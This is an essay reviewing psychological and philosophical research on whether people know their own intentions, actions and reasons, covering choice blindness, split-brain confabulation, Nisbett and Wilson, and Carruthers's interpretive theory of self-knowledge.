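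Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that a weak current to the parietal cortex made patients want to move. One said, "I felt a desire to lick my lips." With a stronger current, the same man said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He had done neither, and recordings from the muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex instead made one patient bend his left wrist, fingers and elbow and turn his forearm, but when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

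People can notice movements they didn't intend. They easily notice when someone else moves their arm, and Penfield's patients noticed the movements he produced and said that he had made them. The lack of an intention could therefore explain why Desmurget's premotor patients didn't feel that they had acted, but not why they didn't feel the arm move. The current must also have kept the sensations from reaching awareness, or kept patients from using them.

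A later study, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020), used electrical current to stop movements that patients intended to make. Twelve awake patients turned a small handle with the right hand while surgeons stimulated the left side of the brain. Eight of them said "OK" while the hand was moving normally and "STOP" if they noticed a difficulty. In four of these eight, current to the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but they still said "OK" on eight of nine trials. In the other four, current to the somatosensory cortex also stopped the hand, and they said "STOP" every time.

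Fornia and colleagues checked whether the patients who said "OK" had been unable to switch to another word. They asked the remaining four patients about the movement just after the current had stopped, and on all four trials the patients said they had carried it out correctly, so a problem with speaking is unlikely. The comparison with the somatosensory cortex is weaker than it looks, because stimulating that area often makes the hand tingle, which could have warned patients that something was wrong.

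| Area and study | Patients | What happened | What patients reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, stronger current (Desmurget) | 3 | No muscle activity | They had moved |
| Premotor cortex (Desmurget) | 4 | Movement | They hadn't moved |
| Premotor cortex during a voluntary movement (Fornia) | 8 | The hand stopped | It was moving, or had moved, normally |
| Somatosensory cortex during a voluntary movement (Fornia) | 4 | The hand stopped | It had stopped |

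In the first three rows, the patient's report matches what they intended to do, or wanted to do after the parietal stimulation, rather than what their body did. These findings come from few patients, and researchers haven't always found the same effects. Christensen and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of healthy people with magnetic pulses and produced no sensation of movement, though they used shorter bursts and mostly aimed at a different spot. *Free will debates* objects that Desmurget and colleagues didn't test whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. That matters for free will but less for the question of access, because the patients were wrong about having moved, whatever the source of the wish.

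### When one's own movement seems to be someone else's

When people with schizophrenia say that an outside force is making their movements, psychiatrists call it a delusion of control. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that faulty prediction makes these movements feel imposed from outside. If so, the condition is nearly the reverse of denial of paralysis, in which patients seem to predict a movement normally but don't notice that it hasn't occurred.

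The main difficulty is that a failed prediction explains why a movement feels strange but not why the patient thinks somebody else is making it. Mrs GP also disowned her hand's movements, but blamed the hand rather than an outside agent. Patients also tend to complain of only some of their movements, although a faulty predictor should affect many more. Something else must lead the patient to that explanation and keep her from rejecting it. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou cite work linking these delusions to trouble distinguishing what is real from what one has imagined, which could be part of the cause.

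People with damage to the parietal cortex can make the opposite mistake and take someone else's movement for their own. In a study that Carota and colleagues describe, patients watched either their own hand or an experimenter's hand making a similar movement. When the patient's movement was clumsy and the experimenter's was smooth, they took the experimenter's hand for their own on nearly 90 per cent of trials. The smooth movement was closer to what they had meant to do. In healthy people, sending the command to move seems to help them recognise their own movements. They recognised their own moving finger in a video more accurately when they moved it themselves, by working a lever with the other hand, than when an experimenter worked the lever.

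### Wegner and the shared pointer

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that everyone works out whether they caused an action, rather than simply feeling it. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people feel they have willed an action if a thought about it comes just before it, the thought fits the action, and nothing else seems to have caused the action.

They tested this with about fifty students. Each student shared control of a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Together they moved a pointer around a screen of small pictures, stopping every half minute or so, and the student rated how much she had intended each stop. On a few trials, the partner forced the pointer to stop at a particular picture, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" through headphones either 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop,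 or 1 second after it. Students gave higher ratings of intention when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

Wegner inferred that people arrive at the feeling of willing an action by interpreting what happened, not by directly perceiving the mind causing it, and he called conscious will an illusion. But the students didn't confidently claim stops they had nothing to do with. Their average ratings stayed fairly near the middle of the scale, and since their hands were on the mouse too, they could reasonably think they had contributed.

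Later experiments tested the same idea in other ways. In a 2004 experiment, participants looked in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward so that his arms appeared to be theirs. They felt more control over the arms if they heard each instruction before the movement, though the average rating was still in the lower half of the scale. In a 2005 experiment, participants and a computer each moved a square around a display. Participants were more likely to think they had stopped the square at a certain place if the experimenters had briefly flashed that place beforehand. These experiments support the claim that a prior thought influences judgements of authorship, but they don't measure how large the effect is with a shared pointer.

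Jenkinson and Fotopoulou think the evidence from paralysed patients favours the rival view that the sense of agency comes from preparing the movement. That seems right for those patients. Wegner's theory explains how people decide whether they caused an event, but the patients reported that the rubber hand had moved even when it stayed still, so there was no event to explain.

### What rare errors reveal about ordinary cases

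Critics of Wegner, including the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, object that occasional illusions don't show that the ordinary experience of acting is an illusion. People misjudge the length of lines in certain drawings, but they can usually see which of two sticks is longer. Experimenters who study errors choose situations where the usual connection between intention and movement is broken, so the error rate in the experiment is not evidence of the error rate in everyday life.

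Suppose a woman believes she has raised her arm whenever she intends to, but her arm in fact fails to go up once in a thousand attempts. Her belief will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but an experimenter who tests only the failures will find it wrong every time. The objection therefore defends the accuracy of ordinary reports well, but it doesn't show that they are based on the movement, since this woman, like the typist who reports "their" out of habit, would never report a failure.

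The comparison patients are better evidence that ordinary reports depend on what happened as well as on what the person intended. Fotopoulou's four patients without denial also intended to move a paralysed hand, and they correctly said that it hadn't moved. But they could see the rubber hand, so they may have known this by perception.

The volunteers who felt their paralysed hands move, Fotopoulou's patients with denial and Desmurget's parietal patients all believed they had moved when they had no sensory evidence of it. So people's beliefs about their actions can't come only from perceiving the results. This doesn't yet refute the thesis that people know their actions only by perception and inference, because these beliefs were false and the paralysed patients may have inferred them from their intentions.

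## Why do people give reasons for choices they did not make?

Fotopoulou's patients were wrong about whether a hand had moved, but people who know exactly what they did can still be wrong about why. Some of the clearest examples come from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres.

### The snow shovel

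The left hemisphere usually produces speech and controls the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one hemisphere of a split-brain patient.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* and *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* both describe an experiment in which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a patient two pictures at once and asked him to choose a related picture with each hand.

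| Hemisphere | Picture it received | What the hand chose | Reason the patient gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (speaks) | A chicken claw | Right hand: a chicken | The claw goes with the chicken |
| Right | A snowy scene | Left hand: a shovel | You need a shovel to clean the chicken coop |

The left hand chose the shovel because of the snow, but the hemisphere that produced the answer had no information about the snow. It had seen only the claw and the left hand choosing a shovel, so the chicken coop was a sensible guess. His explanation of the chicken was probably true and his explanation of the shovel was false, but he introduced both with "Oh, that's simple", and a listener could not have told them apart by his manner.

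The patient could also read with his right hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* describes how experimenters showed the command "stand up" to that hemisphere. When they asked why he had stood, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Such answers are confabulations, false accounts that a person gives sincerely. Gazzaniga attributed them to a "left-brain interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person has just done.

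Early researchers took such cases as evidence that the operation leaves two separate minds in one head, but others now doubt this. *Dual-Brain Psychology*, which defends the idea of two minds, names Pinto and de Haan among the idea's opponents, and *A little history goes a long way* treats it as unresolved whether every patient has two streams of consciousness. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* notes that patients seem ordinary in company and that their hemispheres come to share information by other routes over time. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, patients whose hand disobeys them complain of a misbehaving limb and don't report a second personality. This is weak evidence against a second mind, since one in the right hemisphere would have trouble reporting anything.

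Whether the patient in the snow-shovel case had one mind or two, he gave a reason for his choice even though the information that caused it didn't reach the part of his brain that produces speech. But in a healthy brain, the corpus callosum could have carried the information about the snow. The case proves that people can produce convincing reasons without access to the real ones, but it doesn't prove that they usually do.

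### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, looked for similar errors in people with intact brains. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson point out that, unlike the knit or weave, a pair's position on the table doesn't sound like a good reason for liking it.

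They suggest that the effect may occur because shoppers hold off choosing the first things they see in case something better comes along. If so, a shopper might look along the row and find that the last pair seemed softest. "It seemed softest" would then be a true report of what moved her, although she wouldn't know why it had seemed so. To answer the question about position correctly, she would need a theory of how people shop, which is different from awareness of her own thinking.

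A single question about position is also a poor measure of awareness. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks have criticized research on unconscious influences in general in a similar way. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Another of their experiments has a different weakness. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half the students who gave these answers would have given them anyway. The experiment can show that some students overlooked a cause, but not which ones,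 so the student whose mother uses Tide may have been right.

### When observers give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they would apply to anyone else. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just be giving a common reason for enjoying parties, after quickly checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

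To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave women a job applicant's file and varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with these guesses and with the details' real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

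| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Likeability | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants reported very accurately what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately (.98). Nisbett and Wilson argue that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is close to the definition of privileged access used for actions. Participants may have been right about intelligence only because everyone knows that good grades suggest it, in which case their reports weren't based on how they had judged this applicant.

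The comparison has limits. Observers were almost perfect on intelligence, which left participants no room to do better, so that result can't show whether participants had access or only a good theory. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more broadly that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of access. The other three results count more against the participants, but each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so a single unusual detail could change it greatly.

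Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is also narrower than its reputation suggests. They claim that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes by which something influences a judgement or choice. But they say that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and knows more than an observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans, whereas some theories of self-knowledge as interpretation would imply that people are ignorant of their own minds in general. They also concede that their studies don't rule out accurate reports of a process, for example from people who were told beforehand to pay attention and were interrupted during it. Nisbett and Wilson asked their own questions seconds or minutes later.

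### Explaining a face one rejected

The stocking and detergent studies couldn't identify a particular person who had given a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) did so with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained his choice.

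Each of the 120 participants did this with 15 pairs of faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these switches at the time (46 of 354). The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if we count everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Participants noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the faces made no overall difference. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

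When participants missed a switch, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face in their hand. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations belonged to switched faces, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature can't have guided their choice. Others described the original face, for example by praising the woman's smile when the face in their hand was solemn, so at least some of the original reason had survived.

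People's explanations for choices they did not make sound so much like their ordinary explanations that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a real reason from an invented one. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too, but the similarity doesn't establish this. An accurate witness and a mistaken one can sound equally sure, and these explanations averaged only 33 to 38 characters, about half a dozen words, which leaves little room for differences.

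Later studies have repeated the basic result. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. In that second experiment, 80 people detected 27.5 per cent of the switches. In McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people chose between pensions and detected no more than 37.2 per cent of the switches. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues also found the effect with consumer products and moral judgements, and studies have found it in people's reports of their own symptoms.

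### Three different failures

Someone who gives reasons for choosing a face he rejected may have forgotten which face he chose. He may remember it but not know why he chose it. Or he may trust the experimenter's card over his own memory, as Logan and Crump's typists trusted the screen. The studies differ in which of these explanations they can test.

| Case | Did the person know what he had chosen? | Did he know why? | Did anyone give him a false record? |
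|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-shovel patient | Yes | Not for the shovel | No |
| Stocking shoppers | Yes | Probably not fully | No |
| Participants with switched faces | Often not, or they didn't say so | The experiment can't tell | Yes |

Choice blindness is therefore weaker support for Nisbett and Wilson than it appears. A man who believes he chose the face in his hand will naturally look for reasons in that face. His explanation is false because he is wrong about which face he chose, and he might have explained his actual choice correctly. To test whether people know why they chose, an experimenter has to vary the cause of the choice without switching what they chose, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

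Forgetting can't be the whole explanation of choice blindness either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants rated how sympathetic faces looked on a 10-point scale. The researchers later asked them to explain some of these ratings, after secretly changing three of them by three points. Participants missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when the researchers revealed the trick and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the changed one on only 3 per cent of trials. They also remembered their original ratings no better when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it. Most of them must have kept some memory of their own judgement but failed to use it.

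### A guided interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could use such memories with help. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. After two of each student's three switches, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual. After the other switch, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

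The interviewer took the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what happened first, where the student had looked, and how the student knew the choice was made, but never asked why the student made it. If the student drifted into general explanations, the interviewer led the conversation back to that moment. The student turned the photograph over only after this questioning.

| | After an interview | Without one |
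|---|---|---|
| Noticed the switch at once | 32% (8 of 25) | 10% (5 of 48) |
| Noticed at once or identified it later | 80% (20 of 25) | 33% (16 of 48) |

The gap is large on either measure, but the 80 per cent includes students who recognised the switch only at the end, some after the experimenter had explained it. The interviewer also knew the face was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that interviewers didn't suggest what the face looked like, but a student who has talked about one face for half an hour may sense that something about it matters.

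The interviews also had the student repeatedly picture the original face, and kept the false photograph out of sight meanwhile. Either could have protected the memory, even if the questions about the process of choosing added nothing.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right help. Their students described these processes in detail, and one said she compared the faces by laying one over the other in her mind, like a tracing. But the experiment checked only whether students knew which face they had chosen, and nobody could check whether she had done this. The result is good evidence that people often know more about what they chose than a quick question reveals, but much weaker evidence that they know why they chose it.

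### Noticing and saying nothing

People may also accept a false record because they trust whoever gives it to them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which participants were more likely to object to a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. If they had only forgotten their choice, the experimenter's clumsiness shouldn't have made much difference. Doubts about the experimenter could have made them look more carefully, or made them more willing to mention a switch they had already noticed.

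Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer showed them the wrong photograph as their choice, and they looked at it for five seconds before explaining why they had picked it.

Participants objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time. When the researchers later showed them all the pairs and asked which had been switched, they identified 84 per cent, including more than four in five of those they had not objected to. On average, each participant wrongly identified fewer than one pair as switched. One participant said something like "Huh? I did not choose that" when she saw a wrong picture, and then explained why she had chosen it.

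Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures on the screen. If they knew at the time that the pictures were wrong, they were playing along and giving reasons they didn't believe, so these reasons weren't confabulations.

People can also recognise a switch only in hindsight, especially once they know there were some to find. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changes before the researchers explained them, when asked in general whether they had noticed anything special. Their pupils also widened more at wrong pictures than at right ones, even when they said nothing. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of unreported detection conclusive, which seems too strong for the pupil evidence, because a bodily reaction needn't mean that someone has consciously noticed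 anything. The typists' fingers, for example, slowed after errors that the typists denied.

It's unclear how far this explains the original card trick. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that his interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. Petitmengin's students, who also faced a card trick, identified only a third of the switches without an interview, even after they had heard about the trick and had a chance to pick out the switched photographs. A computer can easily show the wrong picture, but a card that someone slides across a table seems to leave no room for error. Participants in the card experiments probably missed many switches, while many of those at the computer noticed and kept quiet.

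People sometimes trust their own action over its outcome. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that when people reached an outcome they had wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected that outcome with very high confidence. They seem to have relied on the hand movement they had meant to make, which misled them about what they had wanted. This false rejection also changed their later preferences.

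## Is self-knowledge an interpretation of one's own behaviour?

When people explain why they chose a photograph they had rejected, they seem to interpret their own behaviour much as they would somebody else's. Some philosophers and psychologists think people learn nearly everything about their own minds this way, including their intentions and decisions. If that is right, a typist who says she meant to type "their" has interpreted evidence about herself, just as she does when she reads the screen to see what she typed.

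### Ryle and Bem

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that we discover our own motives much as we discover other people's, by noticing what we do and say. He thought the best evidence was our unguarded talk, whether aloud or in our heads. Ryle pointed out that "I want" is usually a request, not a report about the speaker, but anyone who hears it, including the speaker, can treat it as a sign of what the speaker wants.

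Ryle gave a different account of how people know what they are currently doing. A man whistling a tune keeps track of where he is in it, is ready for the next bar and isn't surprised when it comes. If someone asks, he can say what he is whistling. Ryle called this being "alive to" what one is doing, and he thought it required no second process to monitor the action. This account explains how a typist can say at once what she is writing, but not how she would know that she had hit the wrong keys, because she can be ready to type "their" and fail to notice that she has typed "thier".

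Daryl Bem turned the interpretive idea into a psychological theory in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, Bem held that people learn about their attitudes and emotions partly by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances. A woman who isn't sure whether she likes a radio programme may notice that she never turns it off and conclude that she likes it.

Bem's theory allows that people can know some of their attitudes from within. Greenwald (1975) quotes him and a colleague as saying that people infer their attitudes from behaviour only "to the extent that information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Reminding people of their original attitude should therefore make them rely less on their behaviour. The rival theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them,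 predicts that a reminder will produce more attitude change.

### One faculty for every mind

Peter Carruthers removed Bem's limit for most kinds of thought in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), and he summarises the argument in a short essay, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011). He thinks that people have a single "mindreading" faculty for working out what anyone thinks, wants or intends, and that they use it on themselves as well as on others. The faculty receives only sensory information. When people use it on themselves, this includes their inner speech and mental images as well as what they see, hear and feel. The faculty has no direct access to their judgements or decisions, so it has to infer them by interpreting the sensory evidence in context.

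Suppose a woman in a long meeting silently decides to leave early. On Carruthers's theory, she isn't directly aware of the decision. She may hear "I'll slip out at three" in her head or picture the door. Those words could express a decision, a wish or a line she is trying out for a story, and her mindreading faculty interprets them as a decision because that fits the situation. The interpretation happens so quickly that she notices only the result.

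The theory covers judgements, decisions, beliefs and intentions, but it has exceptions. According to Alex Byrne's review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers accepts that people can know what they are seeing, hearing or imagining, and their current feelings of wanting or liking, without interpretation. Carruthers also concludes that there is no conscious agency, because he thinks people are never directly conscious of deciding.

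### The argument from confabulation

Carruthers argues roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes sincerely attribute to themselves thoughts they never had, and they make the same kinds of mistake about other people's thoughts.
2. The best explanation is that in these cases they are interpreting sensory evidence with the faculty they use on other people.
3. If they also had direct access to some of their thoughts, some principle should separate the thoughts they know directly from those they interpret. They should also seldom be wrong about ordinary thoughts they are attending to.
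4. Nobody has found a principle that fits the evidence, and people do go wrong about such thoughts.
5. So people probably know their thoughts only by interpretation.

The first two premises show at most that people sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers needs the third and fourth to show that they always do, and he supports these with experiments in which people argue against their own opinions. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some sign a form saying that they freely agree to take part, while others are led to feel that they have little choice. Afterwards, only the students who felt free report less opposition to higher fees, although their essays are no better argued than the others'.

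Carruthers thinks the students' beliefs haven't changed. Their mindreading faculty registers that they freely did something bad, which makes them uncomfortable. When they get a questionnaire, they try out possible answers in their heads and choose the one that feels best, which is the one that makes the essay seem less bad. If the first question is about how important tuition fees are, they say fees hardly matter and then report as much opposition as before. Carruthers argues that if the students had direct access to their real belief, they would know they were lying and feel worse.

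This is better evidence for his view than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, because the students seem to be wrong about what they think, not just about why. But it depends on the new answer being false. A student who feels uncomfortable about her essay may reconsider the increase when she reads the question, and come to oppose it less. She would then be reporting her new opinion correctly. Carruthers replies that the question should bring her old belief to mind, and that there is no plausible way for it to produce a new one. This reply seems weak, since people often work out what they think only when someone asks. It would help to know whether the students later act on the new answer, for example when they vote on fees.

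### Why self-knowledge would feel direct anyway

If people always interpret themselves, it is odd that almost nobody notices. Carruthers explains this by proposing that the mindreading faculty uses two shortcuts:

- If someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it.
- If someone thinks she is not in a mental state, she is not in it.

These shortcuts save effort with other people. When a colleague says he wants to go home, it's usually safe to assume that he does. But when a person applies the shortcuts to herself, they leave no room for error. If she thinks she has decided to leave, it follows that she has. She may wonder what someone else meant by an ambiguous remark, but the shortcuts keep her from asking the same about her own inner speech.

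Byrne objects that the shortcuts might explain why people think they can't be mistaken about their own minds, but not why they would think they know their minds without interpretation. He doubts that ordinary people have any opinion about whether self-knowledge involves interpretation. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the case against Carruthers, because if people have no such opinion, his theory doesn't contradict common intuition.

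### A mechanism that copies beliefs

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose that the brain has a monitoring mechanism. When a person believes that it is raining, the mechanism copies the representation "it is raining", puts it into the form "I believe that it is raining" and stores the result as a new belief. It does the same for desires and intentions. This process would be simple for a brain and require no theory of how minds work. They argue that a brain with information about its own beliefs would not need such a theory to infer them.

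Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. On their account, a mechanism detects a person's own beliefs and intentions, but to explain what a belief caused, she has to reason with the same theory she uses for other people. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations. Most denied that this had affected them. Nichols and Stich can say that these people knew what they believed about the pill but reasoned badly about its effects.

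This distinction partly supplies the principle Carruthers asks for, since it predicts that people will be right about what they think and often wrong about why. It doesn't explain the tuition essays, if those students really misreported their opinions. Nichols and Stich allow that the mindreading theory can also produce beliefs about oneself that conflict with the mechanism's output, but they don't say which will prevail. That makes their account hard to refute, because they can attribute any mistake to the theory and any success to the mechanism.

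### Looking outwards and making up one's mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. A person who is asked whether she believes there will be a war considers the same facts as if she were asked whether there will be one. Byrne turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. On this view, a woman who judges that whales are mammals can conclude that she believes this.

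Inferring "I believe that p" from the premise that p works even when the premise is false, although it looks like a terrible inference because facts about whales, for example, are no evidence about what someone believes. Byrne's example is someone who reasons from the premise that Carruthers was born in Uganda. He wasn't, but anyone who reasons from that premise believes it, so the conclusion "I believe that Carruthers was born in Uganda" is true.

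Carruthers argues that if the woman answers the question about whales in inner speech, she has to interpret her words, and if she answers it with a silent judgement, she needs some inner sense to detect that judgement before she can apply the rule. Byrne replies that people can reason from a premise without first detecting that they believe it. Someone can conclude from a kettle's whistle that the water is boiling without knowing anything about their own beliefs. I find this reply convincing, and Carruthers accepts an outward-looking account of how people know what they see. But the rule covers only beliefs. The woman can't find out whether she intends to leave at three just by considering whether she will, since she might expect to be thrown out then.

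Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) better explains how people know their intentions. Moran thinks that a person who is asked what she believes or intends normally answers by making up her mind. Asked whether she intends to leave early, she weighs the reasons and decides to leave, and her answer has authority because the decision is hers. By contrast, a woman might accept her therapist's view that she resents her brother but find nothing to resent him for. She then knows about her resentment only as an onlooker would.

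This gives a listener a good reason to ask the woman what she will do, since her answer can commit her to it. It helps less with the past. Deliberating can't settle whether a typist meant to type "their" a minute ago, and if she tries it, she may report the intention she would form now. Carruthers could also ask how the woman knows that she has settled her question, if all she is aware of is a sentence in her head. In *On knowing your own beliefs*, Carruthers (2013) criticises two further accounts, which make knowing that you have a belief part of having it.

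These methods are compatible. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* (2020), recommends a pluralist account on which people know their beliefs in several ways, and how well they know them depends on the case. This seems more plausible than an account with a single method, but it is harder to test unless pluralists say when people use each method.

### Alone and silent

People can sit still and say what they have just decided, with no behaviour to observe. Nichols and Stich think this refutes any theory on which people learn about their minds only from their behaviour and what they remember about themselves. They cite studies in which people solved problems and described how they did it. Some people multiplied 36 by 24 while thinking aloud, so researchers could compare the steps they reported with the steps the problem requires. Others said whether two letters, such as R and P, were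 in alphabetical order. They reported running through a string of letters, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they reported.

The letter study is good evidence that people's reports were based on what they had been doing. But it fits Carruthers's theory just as well as it fits rival theories, because reciting letters in one's head is inner speech, and he accepts that people have access to their inner speech.

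Thoughts without words or images are a harder test for the view that self-knowledge is interpretation. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that sounded at random times and asked what had been in their minds just before each beep. Some described definite thoughts that had involved neither words nor images. Carruthers can say that they inferred these thoughts from their circumstances. For example, someone who finds herself looking at a cereal box in a supermarket might infer that she was wondering whether to buy it. Without an independent record of the thought, nobody can tell whether she remembered it or inferred it.

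A commentator on Carruthers's essay raises a different difficulty. To be justified in treating an inner sentence as a sign of belief, a person seems to need evidence that her inner sentences usually match her beliefs, and she could have gathered that evidence only if she had some other way of knowing what she believed. The argument resembles the regress that faces Paul's typist. Carruthers could answer that the faculty need only be reliable, as eyesight is, and that people can trust it without first checking its record. This explains how self-knowledge could start, but a person relying on the faculty would still have no independent way to catch its mistakes.

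### Can one ability fail without the other?

If people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, damage to it should affect both kinds of knowledge. Evidence from children seems to support the idea of a shared faculty. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff found that before the age of three, children understand what they and others see. Between three and four they understand what they and others want, and at about four they understand that both they and others can have false beliefs. Three-year-olds also often say they saw what was in a drawer when in fact someone told them, and they make similar mistakes about how other people learned something.

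Nichols and Stich reply that the early tasks don't favour either theory. On their account, self-monitoring develops early, and the ability to understand what others see happens to develop early too. The drawer task also tests whether a child can say how she came to know something. That is a question about the cause of her belief, so she could get it wrong even with direct access to the belief itself.

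For adults, they suggest that schizophrenia can impair self-monitoring while leaving mindreading intact, and that autism can do the reverse. Neither case is decisive. According to Blakemore and colleagues, a patient who says that an outside force is moving her arm still knows what she intended. An autistic person may do badly on tests about other people but well on questions about himself because he has more evidence about himself, which Carruthers's theory allows. Even if the two abilities failed together, that wouldn't settle the matter, because one faculty could access a person's own thoughts directly and interpret everyone else's.

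The evidence against Carruthers would be clearer if a patient had lost all ability to attribute thoughts to other people but could still report her own unspoken decisions accurately. A patient who understood others well but not herself would be weaker evidence, unless researchers could show that her inner speech and imagery were intact.

### Is private evidence a privilege?

Byrne considers Carruthers's theory compatible with a good deal of privileged access, although it may seem to make all self-knowledge like that of a man who learns from a mirror that he is angry. Few would say that such a man has introspected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. But nobody else can hear the sentence in the woman's head, and if hearing it makes her more reliable than any observer, her access is privileged in the sense used for actions.

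A person's advantage in knowing her own decisions comes from the evidence she has, not from a special way of using it. If a colleague could overhear her inner speech and share her mental images, he should know her decision about as well as she does. Carruthers also notes that more evidence doesn't always produce better conclusions. For example, an essay writer's discomfort is private evidence, and it seems to mislead her.

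The advantage should be greatest for what people are currently thinking about, because they often put it into inner speech. It should be smallest for their reasons, since a shopper may mention a stocking's knit in inner speech but probably won't mention its position in the row.

### Intentions, actions and reasons

Carruthers's theory has different implications for the three kinds of report.

| Report | What the typist relies on, if Carruthers is right | What would count against him |
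|---|---|---|
| "I meant to type 'their'" | Inner speech, images, the rest of the sentence | She correctly reports an intention when she has none of this evidence |
| "I typed 'their'" | The sight and feel of typing, and perhaps an image of the expected movement | She correctly reports a movement with no sensory evidence, real or imagined |
| "I typed it because the keys belong to them" | Her general ideas about why people choose words, applied to what she noticed | She identifies the real cause better than an observer with the same evidence and ideas |

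The second row is compatible with direct access in the causal sense. Gandevia's volunteers felt something in their paralysed hands because of a motor command, but what they felt was still a sensation. Carruthers could therefore accept that motor commands give people information about their movements, as long as people have to interpret the resulting sensations. His theory rules out direct access only in the stronger, philosophical sense.

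Desmurget's parietal patients reported a wish to move that nothing in their behaviour or surroundings suggested. Their reports don't refute the first row, because Carruthers accepts that people can know a felt desire to lick their lips without interpretation, and that desire isn't yet a decision to lick them.

A better test would have people choose silently between two buttons and report their choice before moving. The experimenter could have them repeat a syllable and hold a complicated pattern in mind, to keep them from putting the choice into words or pictures. She would also need to identify the choice without asking, perhaps from recordings of brain activity. If people still reported their choices accurately, that would be strong evidence against Carruthers's theory. If their reports became much less accurate but their choices were unaffected, Nichols and Stich would have to explain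 why a mechanism that only copies intentions needs words or images to work.

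## What goes wrong when a system must infer its own actions?

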